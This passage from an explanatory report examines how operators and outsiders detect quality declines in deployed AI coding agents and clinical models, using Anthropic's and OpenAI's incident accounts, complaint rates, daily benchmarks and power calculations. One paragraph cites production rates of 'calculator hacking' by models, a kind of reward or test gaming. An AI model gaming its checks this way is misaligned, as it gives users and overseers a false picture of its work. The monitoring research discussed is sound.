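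The third was a new instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If this means 3 percentage points from a pass rate near 50%, detecting it reliably takes about 2,200 runs. With 500 runs, an operator would miss it nearly three times in four. Anthropic does not say how many runs its earlier testing used, so the finding of no decline is weak evidence.

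The API was unaffected throughout and the model behind it had not changed, so the low-cost tests that send the same short prompt to an API would have found nothing. A benchmark that runs inside Claude Code would also have missed the second fault if it finished each task without pausing for an hour. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to release changes gradually when they might reduce the model's intelligence.

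Users who measure a product from outside can mistake a change in what it displays for a change in how the model behaves. After one user published a detailed analysis of Claude Code's behaviour, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that one relevant setting only hid the model's thinking from the interface and did not reduce it. An outside observer who counts visible reasoning cannot distinguish hidden thinking from reduced thinking.

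### Complaints as a detector

Complaints can also grow without one large fault behind them. Around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, more and more users wrote that OpenAI's coding agent had become worse. The Codex team saw no immediate sign of this in its own use of the agent or in its main product metrics. It investigated for a week and found no single cause for a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

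The Codex investigation found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse on evaluations, and a statistical model of user retention gave some support to that finding. The team removed the hardware. More sessions were also running out of context and continuing from a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. This is partly a change in traffic, because the same agent does worse when more people use it for long sessions. A bug in how Codex restricted the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ruled out several possible causes, including two months of prompt changes and two extra newline characters in each request.

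The most useful step was probably a better feedback command, which let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. To illustrate the benefit, suppose users of the example service normally complain about 1 in 1,000 outputs, or 1,000 times a day, and this total varies by about 10% from day to day. A fault then affects 0.8% of outputs and makes users ten times as likely to complain about them.

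| | Complaints a day before the fault | Complaints a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service, fault in 0.8% of outputs | 1,000 | 1,072 |
| Whole service, fault in 16% of outputs | 1,000 | 2,440 |
| Only the servers that produce the 0.8% | 8 | 80 |

The first increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but the second is obvious, which may be why complaints about Claude stood out only after 29 August. The third is also obvious, even though the fault is as small as in the first row. An operator watching hundreds of server groups needs a stricter threshold for each, but a jump from 8 to 80 would exceed almost any threshold.

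Users complain only about failures they recognise and dislike. A programmer notices when an agent stops following its own plan, but a patient may not notice a dangerous dose in a fluent answer, and people who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the example service has no serious failures.

### Public daily benchmarks

After Anthropic's 2025 account, Marginlab, a company that describes itself as independent of the model developers, began testing Claude Code every day. It runs 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark in the same command-line program that customers use. The third column below lists the changes in pass rate that count as statistically significant at the 5% level, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*.

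A true fall equal to the threshold is detected only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured fall smaller as larger. For an 80% chance of detection, the true fall has to be about 1.43 times the threshold.

| Period | Runs | Significant change, in points | Fall detected 80% of the time, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
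| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

These figures assume that Marginlab knows the normal pass rate exactly. If it had only one earlier month for comparison, the last figure would rise to about 4.6 points. A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about once every 20 days, counting false signs of improvement as well as of decline.

The length limit of April 2026, for example, lasted four days, or 200 runs. If it lowered the pass rate on Marginlab's tasks by 3 points, the tracker had only about a 15% chance of finding a significant change before Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A month of runs would have raised that chance to a little over 70%.

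The thresholds treat each run as an independent draw with the same chance of success. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, some of which Claude nearly always solves and others almost never, the results will vary less than that assumption implies, and the test can detect somewhat smaller changes. But the results then cover only those 50 tasks, however often Marginlab repeats them. No such benchmark can detect very rare failures. Even if a particular failure never appears in a month of 1,400 runs, the upper limit on its rate is still about 1 in 470, over 20 times the rate in the example service.

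Cost keeps the samples small, and it also put an early end to DailyBench.

### Failure rates from real traffic

The percentages in the operators' accounts are mostly shares of traffic that a fault reached, not failure rates. Anthropic reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, but not how many answers were worse as a result. The 0.25% for Codex is an upper limit on the share of sessions that one bug affected. Neither figure lets a customer calculate how often the product failed before, during or after the incident.

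OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, by Williams and colleagues, gives rates of specific kinds of misbehaviour on production traffic, including 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. If a developer grades 100,000 replies from each new version and treats 35.2 as the known normal rate, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 54, which is about 50% higher. With a million replies, it has the same chance of detecting a rise of about 15%. Both figures hold only if the grader has not changed.

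A published series of such rates, with the number of replies and the grader's version, would let outsiders apply the detectors for changing rates. A single figure from one release gives them only a baseline for later comparison.

### What operators do and what the statistics require

In their 2025 review of 136 academic and industry sources, Naveed and colleagues distinguish manual, semi-automated and fully automated monitoring. Manual monitoring includes engineers inspecting a system from time to time or relying on user feedback. By that definition, two of the largest AI companies found most of the problems above through manual monitoring, although both also ran automated evaluations. Naveed and colleagues find that tools for tracking performance and drift are more mature than those for concerns such as fairness, privacy and safety. Automated monitoring that operators can adapt to their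 own systems is scarce, and researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that alerted staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the model was raising false alerts. Excess alerts are hard for staff to overlook, but missed cases produce no alert. Dolin and colleagues write that clinicians usually check deployed models by hand, at irregular intervals and with average performance figures. By the time they notice a decline, it may already have harmed patients, and an average can hide a decline that affects only one group.

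Dolin and colleagues want operators to use tests with explicit limits on false alarms and missed changes. If the tests detect both a change in the data and a harmful fall in performance, the operator would identify the affected patients and collect new labels from that group. In the case of the routing error, the same procedure would have led the operator to test each group of servers after complaints changed.

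OpenAI and Anthropic do not state in any of their four accounts how large a decline their tests could have detected, how often the tests raise false alarms or how long they would take to find a given decline. An operator can calculate all three before a release from the number of test runs, the normal pass rate and the alarm rule. The calculation is easy for a pass rate near 50%, but it also requires a definition of failure and enough trusted labels, which are harder to get. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their proposal because they consider monitoring unsolved even for models that only predict a diagnosis or a risk.
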